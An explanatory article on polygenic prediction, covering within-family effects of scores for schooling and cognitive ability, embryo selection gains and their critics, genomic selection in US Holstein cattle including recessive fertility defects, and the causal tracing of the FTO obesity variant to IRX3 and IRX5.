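Okbay and colleagues (2022) ran the largest GWAS of schooling, with about 3 million people. Their score explains up to 14% of the variance in years of schooling among unrelated people, but only about 3.3% within families, according to Gusev's second essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. Variance explained depends on the square of the effect. An R² of 14% corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 and one of 3.3% to 0.18, so roughly half the effect remains when siblings are compared. More data will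 not raise the within-family figure much, because a study of siblings by Howe and colleagues (2022) put the direct effects of all common variants at 4% of the variance in schooling, compared with 13% when it did not separate out the family.

Data from 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins in England and Wales show that schooling is unusual in this respect. The table gives effects in standard deviations of the trait per standard deviation of the score.

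| Trait | Effect among unrelated people | Effect within twin pairs | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult height | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% |
| Adult body-mass index | 0.39 | 0.29 | 76% |
| Exam results at 16 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Educational attainment | 0.29 | 0.17 | 58% |
| Adult cognitive ability | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |

The share also varies between countries. Starr, Ruks and colleagues (2025), in *Within- and between-family genetic effects on educational achievement vary across countries*, compared 8,115 non-identical twins aged 7 to 19 from Britain, the United States, Sweden and Germany. They attribute 10% to 65% of the population-level prediction of school achievement to environmental confounding. The term "environmental" is a little loose here, because the estimate includes everything that drops out when researchers compare twins, including the partly genetic effects of assortative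 mating.

Family socioeconomic status accounted for 29% to 100% of the confounding. That range is hard to interpret because measures of status usually include the parents' education, which is close to what the score predicts. The differences did not follow the children's ages or whether a country sorts pupils into different types of school. Starr and colleagues conclude that explanations for the source of the confounding are still speculative.

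### If schools turned away red-haired children

Comparing siblings removes the family's influence but keeps every social influence that depends on the pupil's own DNA. The sociologist Christopher Jencks made this point in the 1970s by imagining a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school.

Suppose 4% of children there have red hair and get no schooling, while the rest average 12 years with a standard deviation of 3. A predictor that only identified the genotype for red hair would then explain about 39% of the variance in schooling. It would pass a held-out test on other children of the same generation. It would also pass a sibling test, because when one sibling inherits red hair by chance and another inherits brown, the red-haired child gets on average 12 fewer years of schooling. Editing that gene in an embryo would have changed the child's education, so by the usual definition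 the variant has a large direct genetic effect on schooling.

Now the government repeals the rule. The predictor explains none of the variation in schooling among children who start school afterwards, though no one's DNA has changed. Hair pigment did cause low schooling, but only in combination with the rule, and neither the GWAS nor the sibling study contained information about the rule.

Real cases are usually less blatant. Plomin and von Stumm describe *evocative* effects, where a child's inherited tendencies prompt reactions from others, such as extra help from a teacher, and *active* effects, where children seek out surroundings that suit them, such as studious friends. Both can differ between siblings, so within-family estimates include them in the direct effect. In *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, Porneso (2026) gives a historical example close to Jencks's, in which a score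 fitted to the education of women in the 16th century would be useless for predicting education today.

Accuracy also varies among people living at the same time and in the same country. Mostafavi and colleagues (2020) showed that within a single ancestry group, the accuracy of polygenic scores depends on people's age, sex and socioeconomic status. Differences in the correlations between variants explain much of the loss of accuracy between ancestries, but these correlations are nearly constant within such a group, so something else must explain the variation there. The score for schooling was less accurate among the best-off people, and the estimated heritability was lower too.

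Gusev notes that later studies found the same pattern for IQ and in a second population. He suggests that poorer schools may let pupils with small inherited difficulties fall behind, whereas richer ones help them catch up, though nobody has established this. If he is right, the scores would become less predictive as more children got such help.

### A company's score for cognitive ability

In 2026, researchers at Herasight, a company that scores embryos for prospective parents, published a polygenic score that explained 16.4% of the variance in a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning, compared with about 10% at most for earlier scores. They tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in UK Biobank whose data they had not used to fit the score. The score's effect within families was about 0.88 times its effect among unrelated people (standard error 0.05). Among 736 pairs of American children,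 the ratio was 0.96, but with a larger standard error of 0.13.

This is much higher than the 51% for adult cognitive ability among the British twins. One reason may be that the Herasight team left out GWAS data on years of schooling, because those data predict less well within families. Okbay and colleagues had also found that prediction within families weakens much less for cognitive test scores than for schooling. But the twin study used a score for intelligence too, so the choice of trait may not explain the whole difference. The samples also differed in age and in the tests they took, and the twin estimate for adults is imprecise.

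All the authors work for Herasight and own shares in it, and the company paid for the research. They declined to publish the weights or the full method because both are part of a product the company sells. All three reviewers asked for the details, and one strongly recommended rejecting the paper without them. The editors published it but acknowledged that outsiders can't verify the reported accuracy. But the team repeated its tests with a score built from public data and reports that its main conclusions held.

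The team filled gaps in its training data by predicting missing test results from other information about each person, including socioeconomic data. Outsiders would particularly want to examine this step because it could have built social differences into the weights. The sibling comparison is the main protection against that, so the 0.88 is more informative than the 16.4%.

Much of the argument about the score's size concerns a correction for measurement error. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice get noticeably different results. Their two results correlate at only about 0.61. To estimate the score's relationship with underlying ability, the team divided the within-family effect by the square root of that number:

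0.355 / √0.607 ≈ 0.456

The correction raises the within-family R² from about 13% to 21%. Gusev reportedly called the same correction a "fudge factor" when the company released earlier figures. The correction is standard, and parents presumably care more about ability than about one result on a short test. But it assumes that all instability in the test scores is noise, and the corrected figure refers to an underlying ability that nobody has observed.

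Gusev published his objections earlier, about a test for adults from another company, Nucleus. One objection was that such scores are very inaccurate. He cited a score that explained 2.9% of the variance in a cognitive test, and another, built to predict schooling, that explained about 6%. If Herasight's figures are right, this objection is out of date. The figures are also consistent with the upper limit Gusev gave. Howe and colleagues estimated that the direct effects of common variants explain 14% of the variance in measured IQ, and the new score's uncorrected figure is just below that.

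His other objections still hold. Most of the associated variants are only proxies for causal ones, and nobody can know in advance how well a score will work for people from a different background. In the American data, Herasight's score kept only 66% of its effect among African American children, so it explained about 44% as much variance.

The company's team found no sign that family income or parental education changed the score's effect in American children. This is compatible with Mostafavi and colleagues' finding that accuracy differs between groups. An extra unit of score may add the same amount to ability in every family, while other causes of variation are larger in some groups, which would make the score less accurate there.

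### Choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos

In vitro fertilisation often produces several embryos. A company can read the DNA of each one and calculate its polygenic score, and the parents can then choose which embryo to transfer. Unlike gene editing, this does not alter any DNA. Within-family effects are the relevant ones for this choice, because the embryos have the same parents and would grow up in the same home.

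The average gain from choosing the top scorer instead of picking at random follows from four numbers. IQ has a standard deviation of 15. Herasight's corrected figure for the within-family effect is 0.456. The variance of scores among siblings is half that in the population, so their standard deviation is √0.5, or 0.707, times the population's. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean.

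gain = 15 × 0.456 × 0.707 × 1.163 ≈ 5.6 IQ points

With the uncorrected effect of 0.355, the gain is 4.4 points. Both results rest on further assumptions:

- The parents have five viable embryos, and the one they choose leads to a birth.
- They choose on this score alone.
- They do not resemble each other in their scores, since that would reduce the variation among their embryos.
- The laboratory reads an embryo's DNA as accurately as an adult's.
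- An effect estimated in older British adults of European ancestry will hold for a child who grows up decades later.

The expected gain depends heavily on the assumption about the birth. If each transfer has a 50% chance of success and the parents work down the ranking until one succeeds, the gain falls from 5.6 points to about 3.2.

Published estimates of the gain from embryo selection vary widely. In 2019 Karavani and colleagues, in *Cell*, estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. Gusev calculated about 3.5 points with ten embryos using the scores available at the time, and 6 points with the best score common variants could ever provide. In September 2026, Nucleus announced a new model with a headline figure of 14 points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. The gain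 over an average embryo is half that.

| Estimate | Five embryos | Ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Gusev, scores of the time | – | 3.5 |
| Gusev, best possible score | – | 6 |
| Nucleus, 2026 | about 5 | about 7 |
| Calculation above, uncorrected effect | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Calculation above, corrected effect | 5.6 | 7.4 |

These estimates differ mainly in the accuracy assumed for the score. Nucleus claims that its score explains 19% of the variance in underlying ability between siblings. Putting that into the formula gives a gap of 10.8 points between the best and worst of five embryos, matching the company's figure. Working backwards from the 2019 estimate of 2.5 points gives an R² of about 4%. Gusev objects to quoting the gap at all, because parents without the score would in effect pick an embryo at random, not the worst one.

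An average gain of 5.6 points also leaves a lot of uncertainty about any particular choice. If the variance of underlying ability among siblings is half that in the population, as it is for the score, the higher-scoring of two embryos would have the higher ability only about 65% of the time. In September 2026, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately determine which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal.

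Selection may also change traits that the parents did not choose, because one variant can influence several traits (*pleiotropy*). Variants associated with more schooling also tend to be associated with a higher risk of bipolar disorder. Gusev calculates that choosing the best of ten embryos for schooling could multiply the child's risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4. To look for side effects, Herasight's team tested its own score against 20 psychological outcomes in American children and found almost entirely favourable associations. But the team compared unrelated children, so these associations may partly reflect the children's families.

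Professional bodies largely oppose polygenic screening of embryos. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concludes that clinics should not offer it even for diseases, and that selecting for traits such as intelligence is outside the scope of reproductive medicine. It warns that relative risks can mislead patients. For instance, a 35% lower risk of type 1 diabetes is a reduction of only 0.12 percentage points, because the disease is rare. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology considers predictions for individuals highly unreliable. Porneso reports that the International Society of Psychiatric Genetics regards polygenic scores as research tools and does not recommend them for clinical use. He also reports that geneticists are divided, since some of their colleagues turned out to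 be behind the companies.

### The dispute over prediction and explanation

Plomin and von Stumm defend prediction without explanation. They want to use polygenic scores as an early warning system, for example to find children who are likely to need help before they have fallen behind. For that purpose, they argue, it doesn't matter whether a score works through the child's brain, the books at home or the region where the family lives. They say that calling the score confounded or inflated as a predictor "confuses explanation and prediction". They extend the argument even to the chopsticks example, saying that any inherited difference that predicts a trait could count as legitimate once researchers have specified the trait and the population. But von Stumm also co-wrote the four-country twin study, which describes the predictions as environmentally confounded.

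Their argument is sound for forecasting in the same population. The red-hair predictor would have identified the children who were going to miss school. But a forecast is useful only if it adds to what people already know, and they already know a lot that helps predict schooling. Gusev cites a 2018 study in which parents' education alone explained more than 20% of the variance in schooling, and accounting for it cut the accuracy of the polygenic score from 12% to 5%. In another study, most of the score's remaining accuracy disappeared once the researchers also accounted for pupils' first school grades. The case for using scores is therefore strongest before a child has any grades, which is when Plomin and von Stumm want to use them.

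In 2023, the sociologist Callie Burt criticized the use of these scores in social science, arguing mainly that environmental effects are mistaken for genetic ones. Sibling comparisons address part of this problem by removing the influence of shared parents and ancestry. They don't address the part that Jencks's example illustrates, where a society treats people differently because of an inherited characteristic and the result looks like a genetic effect on schooling.

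*Why I am not a polygenic score nihilist* argues that critics underrate the predictive power that remains. It estimates that moving from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a schooling score would raise a person's chance of going to university by about 15 percentage points. By its account, Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to richer areas, changed outcomes less than a difference of one standard deviation in the score does. The 15-point effect is substantial but much smaller than the 50-point gap between the top and bottom tenths that Plomin and von Stumm report, although the two figures may come from different scores and populations. The comparison with the housing experiment is also uneven, because a government can help a family move but cannot raise a living child's polygenic score.

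The psychologist Eric Turkheimer objects that behavioural geneticists have repeatedly shown that genes and behaviour are related, but have rarely traced how a difference in DNA leads to a difference in a complex behaviour. Larger studies and better scores do not provide that explanation, and even the first biological step is still unknown for most variants.

The philosopher James Woodward and the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler take a middle position, that scores reflect causes without identifying them. One reason scores don't identify causes is that very different sets of letters can add up to the same total. Two pupils with identical scores may share almost none of the relevant letters. One may find reading easy and the other may be unusually persistent, and the score would not distinguish them. A score can still carry information about causes, because many of the letters it counts have effects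 or sit close to letters that do.

Because chance determines which variants each sibling inherits, a within-family effect shows that inherited differences, in the scored variants or close to them, changed the outcome for the people studied under the conditions they lived in. That rules out the parents' income and the family's region as explanations for the difference between two siblings. It doesn't identify the variants responsible, the tissues they act in or the steps that follow, some of which may take place outside the body. Among UK Biobank siblings, an increase of one standard deviation in Herasight's score was associated with 0.10 standard deviations more family income. Employers, tax rules and the choice of a spouse also affect family income, so a full account of that effect would have to include them. The score contains no information about how they work, and a teacher who knew a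 pupil's score would still not know what to change to help.

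## Dairy cattle: breeding by genomic prediction

Dairy breeders have used *genomic selection* on whole populations since 2009. They estimate the effects of variants across the genome in animals with performance records, then use those estimates to choose young animals as parents from their DNA. Breeders have already compared many of these predictions with the results, which will take decades for parents who choose an embryo by the same kind of score. Genomic selection has greatly sped up the genetic improvement of US Holsteins, the black-and-white dairy cows, although breeders still don't know most of the causal variants.

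### Ranking bulls before they have daughters

A bull gives no milk, so breeders used to judge him by his daughters. He entered a *progeny test* at about one year old. Farmers bred cows with his semen, waited for the female calves to grow up and have calves of their own, and recorded their milk. By then he was at least five years old, according to *Genomic Selection in Dairy Cattle* (Wiggans, Cole and colleagues, 2016), an account of the US Department of Agriculture's programme.

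Geneticists first hoped to save time by finding the genes responsible for each trait. *Genomic selection in livestock populations* recounts that they occasionally identified a causal mutation, but only where it accounted for an unusually large share of the genetic variance. Most traits that matter to farmers depend on many variants with small effects.

In *Prediction of total genetic value using genome-wide dense marker maps*, Meuwissen, Hayes and Goddard (2001) proposed skipping the search. Nobody could yet measure enough variants cheaply, so they simulated a genome and tested methods for estimating the effects of about 50,000 combinations of neighbouring markers (variants used to track nearby DNA) all at once. They judged each method by its *accuracy*, the correlation between an animal's predicted and true genetic value.

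Ordinary regression couldn't estimate so many effects from a limited number of records. Keeping only the largest effects gave an accuracy of 0.32, partly because effects inflated by chance were the most likely to be selected. A method that kept every effect but shrank it towards zero reached 0.73, more than twice as high. It did so despite assuming that every stretch of chromosome contributes equally to the variance, which was far from true in the simulation. Methods that let the stretches differ reached 0.85.

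Hayes told Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, that the paper "sat in the cupboard" until the technology arrived. In December 2007 a company released a chip that read 54,001 variants in cattle DNA, and the first official US forecasts followed in January 2009. Statisticians make these forecasts by regressing animals' existing conventional evaluations on the animals' letter counts, for more than 30 traits. A calf's forecast is a weighted sum of its own letter counts, plus a term for inherited differences that the variants miss.

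Wiggans and colleagues compared forecasts made for young Holstein bulls in August 2011 with their daughters' records in December 2014. The table shows the variance explained by the average of the parents' evaluations and then by the forecast that includes DNA.

| Trait | Parent average | With DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Milk yield | 28.2% | 56.8% |
| Protein yield | 30.6% | 51.3% |
| Fat percentage | 24.6% | 73.0% |
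| Length of productive life | 27.4% | 47.3% |
| Somatic cell score (a sign of udder infection) | 19.0% | 44.5% |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | 17.4% | 30.2% |

The figures somewhat understate the method's accuracy because breeders had already selected among these bulls, which narrowed the differences between them. The forecasts slightly overestimated milk yield, by 73 kg on average.

*Genomics in animal breeding from the perspectives of matrices and molecules* calls genomic selection the "crowning achievement of the statistical perspective" in the field, as opposed to the search for causal variants. In Holsteins, the variants with the largest effects on milk and fat lie near the gene *DGAT1* on chromosome 14. Most of the others have small effects and are spread evenly over the chromosomes.

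### The breeder's equation

The main benefit of a DNA forecast is that it comes early. The *breeder's equation* shows how much this matters:

gain per year = i × r × σ ÷ L

Here i is the selection intensity, or how far the chosen parents rank above the average candidate, in standard deviations. r is the accuracy of the ranking, and σ is the standard deviation of true genetic values. L is the generation interval, the average age of the parents when their offspring are born.

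Suppose that σ is 300 kg of milk and that breeders keep the top 5% of candidates, which makes i about 2.06. With a progeny test, r might be 0.90 and L seven years:

2.06 × 0.90 × 300 ÷ 7 ≈ 79 kg per year

A DNA forecast might have an accuracy of only 0.70 but allow breeders to use a bull at a much younger age, so that L is 2.5 years:

2.06 × 0.70 × 300 ÷ 2.5 ≈ 173 kg per year

The less accurate method more than doubles the rate of progress. The two methods would produce equal progress only if its accuracy fell to about 0.32, which was the accuracy of the crudest method in the 2001 simulation. In practice, breeders lost little accuracy. By 2016, the estimated accuracy of milk forecasts for nearly all young Holstein bulls was between 0.85 and 0.89.

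### Holsteins after 2008

A real herd has four kinds of parent, because breeders choose the fathers and mothers of bulls much more strictly than those of ordinary cows. The yearly gain is the genetic advantage of the selected parents, summed over the four groups, divided by the sum of their generation intervals. *The effectiveness of genomic selection for milk production traits of Holstein dairy cattle*, a Korean study, cites these American intervals:

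| Parents | Before genomic selection | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | about 7 years | 3 years |
| Fathers of cows | about 7 years | 5 years |
| Mothers of bulls | about 4 years | 3 years |
| Mothers of cows | about 4 years | 3.6 years |

The total falls from 22 to 14.6 years, which on its own would raise the yearly gain in every trait by about 50%. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016) found in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle* that the interval for fathers of bulls had dropped below 2.5 years after seven years. They estimated that yearly genetic gains had risen by 50–100% for milk, fat and protein yield. For fertility, productive life and udder health, the gains were three to four times as large as before.

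Shorter generation intervals can explain much of the increase for yield, but not the threefold or fourfold increase for fertility and health. The chosen parents must also have been genetically better for those traits than earlier parents were. Their heritability is low, so a cow's own record mostly reflects management and luck. Genomic prediction helps most with such traits because it pools information from thousands of relatives. Progress in them had also been close to zero, so even a modest gain was a large proportional increase.

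Canadian Holsteins show a similar pattern. Canadian Dairy Network's *Genetic Progress with Genomics* (2022) compares five-year genetic gains before genomics with those for 2016–2021. The gain in milk rose from 345 to 561 kg, in fat from 14 to 37 kg and in protein from 12 to 27 kg.

Comparing progress before and after genomic selection can exaggerate its effect, because breeding goals also changed and American progress was already accelerating. American breeders rank bulls by *net merit*, an estimate of lifetime profit in dollars. The average net merit of newly marketed Holstein bulls rose by about $19 a year in the early 2000s, $48 a year just before genomic selection and $85 a year afterwards.

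The French results are less impressive. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that the generation interval for Holstein bulls halved but the yearly gain rose by only 33%. If halving the interval alone doubles the gain, the product of intensity, accuracy and genetic variation must have fallen by about a third.

### More milk and fewer pregnancies

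Long before genomic selection, breeders had shown that selecting for a measured trait can greatly change a population and can also affect other traits. Between 1964 and 2004, the average yearly milk yield of US Holsteins rose from 6,309 to 11,324 kg. Their fertility fell steadily over the same period, and by 2004 a cow took about 30 days longer to conceive.

From 1964, the University of Minnesota maintained an unselected line of Holsteins alongside a line selected for milk, under the same management. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that milk yield and fertility did not change in the unselected line, while the selected line followed the national trend of rising yield and falling fertility. This is strong evidence that selection for milk, rather than changes in feed or how hard the cows were worked, caused the decline in fertility, although it doesn't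 identify the genes involved.

The likely explanation is *pleiotropy*, the influence of one variant on several traits. A gene may have separate functions in different tissues, so that a change in it alters two traits independently. Or a variant may affect one trait, which then affects another. For example, a variant that makes a cow put more of her energy into milk after calving will also lower her fertility if it leaves her too little energy to resume normal cycles.

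Linkage disequilibrium can look like pleiotropy. If one variant raises milk yield and a neighbouring variant lowers fertility, animals will usually inherit both effects together. But paired chromosomes exchange segments when parents make eggs or sperm, which eventually separates the two variants. Breeders can then keep one without the other, which they can't do when a single variant has both effects.

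These shared influences, added over the whole genome, produce a *genetic correlation* between two traits. If the correlation between milk and fertility is −0.3, selection for milk alone lowers fertility by 0.3 genetic standard deviations for every one that milk gains. At that correlation many animals are still good at both, and breeders can find them by ranking animals on an index, a weighted sum of the two forecasts.

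The next table shows one generation of selection under this correlation, assuming perfect forecasts and parents that average one standard deviation above the mean on the index. Changes are in genetic standard deviations.

| Weight on fertility (milk = 1) | Change in milk | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | +0.87 | +0.21 |
| 1 | +0.59 | +0.59 |

Giving fertility half as much weight as milk reduces progress in milk by 13% and makes fertility improve instead of decline. Breeders can do this without knowing which variants connect the traits, as long as they measure both.

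US breeding goals began to include productive life and udder health in 1994, and fertility evaluations became available in the early 2000s, according to the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Impact on U.S. Dairy*. García-Ruiz and colleagues found that the genetic trend in fertility was close to zero just before genomic selection began and clearly favourable afterwards. The new goals probably stopped most of the decline in fertility, and genomic predictions then made it much easier to find bulls with fertile daughters.

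A trait that nobody records can still deteriorate. In slides titled *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, Misztal and Lourenco list anecdotal industry reports of shorter teats, more calf deaths and greater sensitivity to heat in dairy cattle, and ask whether pleiotropy or recessive genes are responsible. Better management may hide such problems for years.

### The bull Chief and the missing calves

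A *recessive* variant affects only animals that inherit two copies. The Holstein bull Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, carried one that kills embryos. Through artificial insemination he had more than 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and 2 million great-granddaughters, according to *A Review of Selected Genes with Known Effects on Performance and Health of Cattle*. Several of his male descendants also became prominent bulls.

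About half his offspring inherited the mutation, but it went unnoticed because one copy did no visible harm. The losses began when farmers bred his descendants with one another. If both parents are carriers, a quarter of their embryos inherit two copies and die, usually 60 to 200 days into pregnancy. Farmers saw only that a cow had lost a calf, which happens for many reasons.

A milk forecast built on living cows can't detect a genetic variant that kills embryos with two copies, because carriers milk normally and the dead embryos never produce a record. Geneticists found such variants by checking whether animals they expected to exist were missing. Suppose one Holstein in 20 carries one copy of a particular *haplotype*, a stretch of neighbouring DNA letters inherited as a block. The haplotype then makes up 2.5% of all copies of that stretch, so under random mating about 0.025² of animals,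 or 62 in every 100,000, should have two copies. If geneticists examine 100,000 animals and find none, chance is not a plausible explanation.

By the time they ran this search, US breeders had sent in DNA from hundreds of thousands of animals. The search revealed five such stretches in three breeds, and geneticists could link all five to reduced fertility. *Bovine Exome Sequence Analysis and Targeted SNP Genotyping of Recessive Fertility Defects* reports that breed associations and insemination companies began naming carriers in August 2011. Farmers could then avoid risky matings without anyone needing to know which gene was responsible.

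Researchers found the gene for Chief's haplotype by sequencing the DNA of carriers and non-carriers. A single changed letter in *APAF1* cuts off about 54% of the protein it encodes. The protein helps cells destroy themselves, a normal part of development, and embryos need it to form a nervous system. According to *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle*, a 2024 review, the mutation caused an estimated 525,000 abortions worldwide over 35 years and cost the industry $420 million.

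Now that the mutation is known, laboratories can test for it directly. The earlier haplotype test was sometimes wrong because two stretches of DNA can look alike on a chip when only one contains the mutation. *Allele Frequency of APAF1 Mutation in Holstein Cattle in Brazil* describes a cheap direct test that needs no sequencing. Breeders can also keep using an excellent bull that carries the mutation, provided they mate him with non-carriers.

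### Why marker effects go out of date

The marker weights used in genomic prediction lose accuracy as the population changes. Part of their accuracy comes from markers that lie close to causal variants, and recombination separates some of these pairs each generation. This loss is slow. If the chance of separation is 1% per generation, about 95% of the original correlation remains after five generations (0.99⁵).

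Another part of the accuracy comes from family resemblance. Markers show which calves share long stretches of DNA with successful bulls, but an animal shares only half as much DNA with a grandparent as with a parent. Accuracy that rests on family resemblance alone is multiplied by about 0.71 (√0.5) each generation, so an accuracy of 0.70 falls to 0.50 after one generation and 0.35 after two.

In *Persistence of accuracy of genomic estimated breeding values over generations in layer chickens*, Wolc, Arango, Settar and colleagues tested this in real flocks. Genomic forecasts kept their accuracy better than pedigree forecasts, but their accuracy still dropped substantially in the first generation. The researchers recommended re-estimating the effects every generation.

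Selection makes the weights lose accuracy faster. As breeders favour a DNA letter, it becomes common and accounts for less of the remaining variation. A larger share of that variation then comes from variants whose effects the model estimated less well. In simulations, accuracy falls faster when breeders select on the forecast than when animals mate at random.

The US programme therefore recalculates its forecasts every month with new performance records. Cole (2025) writes in *How genomics transformed intensive dairy genetic improvement* that continued recording has proved essential. Early on, many people had asked whether farmers could record less, since DNA forecasts seemed to make milk records less valuable.

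### Faster gains and rising inbreeding

By 2025, the US database held DNA results from more than 10 million animals, over 90% of them female. Cole reports that the yearly gain in protein yield had almost doubled for Holstein bulls and that the gain in fat yield had risen by about half. He attributes 67% of the increase in protein production since 2009 to genetics and the rest to management. Generation intervals are now close to the biological minimum, so breeders can't shorten them much further without advanced laboratory methods.

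Future progress therefore depends more on the other terms in the breeder's equation, including the remaining genetic variation, which inbreeding reduces. When most breeders rank animals by similar forecasts, they tend to choose the same families, and short generations allow more rounds of selection per decade. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection in North American Holstein cattle* measured inbreeding as the share of an animal's genome made up of long stretches where its two copies are identical. The average rose from 12% for animals born in 2011 to 15% for those born in 2016.

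In 2026 the trade publication The Bullvine cited industry estimates that the breed's *effective population size* could fall below 50 if current trends continue. This is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose diversity at the same rate. In an idealised population of size N, inbreeding rises by 1/(2N) per generation, or 1% when N is 50. Inbreeding was already rising about twice that fast between 2011 and 2016, although the animals in the study may not represent the whole breed. Breeders can also use DNA to limit inbreeding, by choosing mates that share fewer stretches of it.

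### Conditions that people do not share with cattle

The structure of the dairy industry removes much of the confounding that affects polygenic scores for schooling. A bull never meets most of his daughters, so he can influence their milk only through his DNA. His daughters live on many farms, so no single unusually good or bad farm determines his ranking. Farmers also control the cows' feed and living conditions, and can keep them much the same for the next generation. Human parents, by contrast, shape their children's home environment as well as passing on DNA, and schools and laws may change considerably between generations.

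Cattle breeders also had exceptional data. Some countries have recorded milk yields since the late 19th century, and insemination companies kept frozen semen from bulls whose daughters already had records. One bull can have thousands of daughters, whereas most people have few siblings. Even so, a model fitted to one breed predicts poorly in another, much as human polygenic scores lose accuracy when applied to people of other ancestries.

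Feedback also comes quickly. The bulls ranked in August 2011 had daughters with records by December 2014, so breeders could correct errors before many generations had passed. Someone who selected an embryo for cognitive ability in 2026 would wait until the 2040s for an adult test result.

Finally, dairy farmers largely agree on which traits they want, and they can stop using animals that fall short. The net merit index gives each trait an economic value, and US evaluators calculate preliminary forecasts every week so that farmers can remove low-ranking heifers before paying to raise them. If a bull's daughters perform poorly, farmers stop buying his semen. Families can't discard a child when a prediction fails, and they don't agree on how much a point of IQ is worth compared with a lower risk of illness. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (Plomin, 2023) quotes an early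 review arguing that researchers had to work out the genetics of behaviour in species whose breeding they could control, which excluded people.

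## Obesity, sickle cell disease and the proposal to edit many variants

Dairy breeders can manage without knowing the causal variants because a calf inherits DNA in long stretches. Gene editing changes individual letters, so researchers must identify the causal ones. They have largely traced two associations, one with obesity and one with a blood protein, to their causes, and work on the second led to an approved treatment. A rival proposal is to edit dozens or hundreds of associated letters without working out how any of them works.

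### From the *FTO* association to two distant genes

In 2007, genome-wide association studies linked body weight to variants in *FTO*, the "fat mass and obesity associated" gene. People with two copies of the risk version weighed about 3 kg more than people with none, according to *RNAs and RNA-Binding Proteins in Immuno-Metabolic Homeostasis and Diseases*. No other common variants have a stronger association with obesity.

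Researchers mainly suspected that the variants acted through *FTO* itself. Its protein removes small chemical tags from RNA, and mouse experiments seemed to confirm that it affects weight. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* recounts that changing the gene's activity in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that regulates appetite, altered how much mice ate, and that mice with less of the protein had less fat. But *The importance of considering regulatory domains in genome-wide analyses* notes that human studies found no link between the variants and *FTO*'s activity. The variants also don't alter the protein, because they lie in introns, which cells cut out of the RNA before using it to build a protein.

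But an intron can contain an *enhancer*, a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene. DNA folds, so an enhancer can touch a gene far away along the strand. In 2014, researchers mapped these contacts and found that the obesity region touches the starting point of another gene, *IRX3*, in humans, mice and zebrafish. In human brain samples, the variants were associated with the activity of *IRX3* but not of *FTO*. Mice without *Irx3* weighed 25–30% less than normal mice, mainly because they had less fat.

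Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues (2015), in *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans*, looked for the causal letter, the cells it acts in and the genes it acts on. Their 89 candidate variants were spread over about 47,000 letters and were all highly correlated with one another.

To find the cells, they compared maps of active DNA in 127 human cell types. The region contained an unusually long enhancer in the precursors of fat cells. In a laboratory test, the version with the risk letters was 2.4 times as active as the other version.

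The folded DNA brought eight genes within reach of this enhancer. The researchers grew fat-cell precursors from 100 healthy people of normal weight, of whom 52 had two copies of the risk version and 48 had none. Two of these genes, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, up to 1.2 million letters away, were about twice as active in the precursors with the risk version. The researchers could not detect the difference in whole fat tissue, where few of the cells are precursors.

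Fat-cell precursors can develop into white fat cells, which store energy, or beige ones, which burn it as heat. Cells with the risk version produced about a fifth as much heat as the others. When the researchers suppressed *IRX3* or *IRX5* in them, heat production rose sevenfold. Raising the activity of these genes in cells without the risk version reduced heat production. Blocking *Irx3* in the fat tissue of mice made them leaner than other mice, although they ate and moved as much.

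To find the causal variant, the researchers ranked the candidates by how well evolution had preserved the pattern of protein-binding sites around each one. At the highest-ranked variant, rs1421085, the risk version has a C where the other version has a T. The protein ARID5B binds to the DNA and reduces the enhancer's activity only when the T is present.

Finally, the researchers used the gene editor CRISPR to change the C to a T in fat cells from a patient with the risk version. *IRX3* and *IRX5* became less active, and heat production rose sevenfold. This is the best evidence that the letter is causal, because the edit did not change the other 88 candidates. But the experiment used one patient's cells in a dish, and it cannot show how much of the 3 kg difference in body weight comes from heat production in fat.

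### Disputes about *IRX3*, and the case against the nearest gene

Researchers still disagree about what *IRX3* does in fat. A 2017 paper, *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes*, reports that the gene encourages white fat cells to become heat-producing ones, the opposite of the 2015 result. It also found less *IRX3* activity in the fat under the skin of obese people, though this could be a result of obesity rather than a cause. Rare variants that alter the IRX3 protein were found in 19 of 861 obese people and 9 of 916 lean ones, a difference that is barely statistically significant. However, *Human abdominal subcutaneous-derived active beige adipocytes carrying FTO rs1421085 obesity-risk alleles* (2023) found that human beige fat cells with the risk letter have a lower capacity to produce heat. That supports the claim about the letter and, less directly, the claim about *IRX3*.

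Researchers also disagree about which tissue the risk letter acts in. Blocking *Irx3* in the hypothalamus also makes mice leaner, although Claussnitzer and colleagues report that it reduced fat by only 19%, compared with 57% when the gene was blocked in fat tissue. People with the risk letter tend to eat more as well as have more fat, which is easier to explain if the letter acts in the brain. The review *Irx3 and Irx5* describes the two genes as regulating the formation of new nerve cells in the hypothalamus after birth. The letter may well act in both tissues. There may also be more than one causal variant, since *Complete re-sequencing of a 2Mb topological domain encompassing the FTO/IRXB genes* reports a second region associated with obesity, close to *IRX5*.

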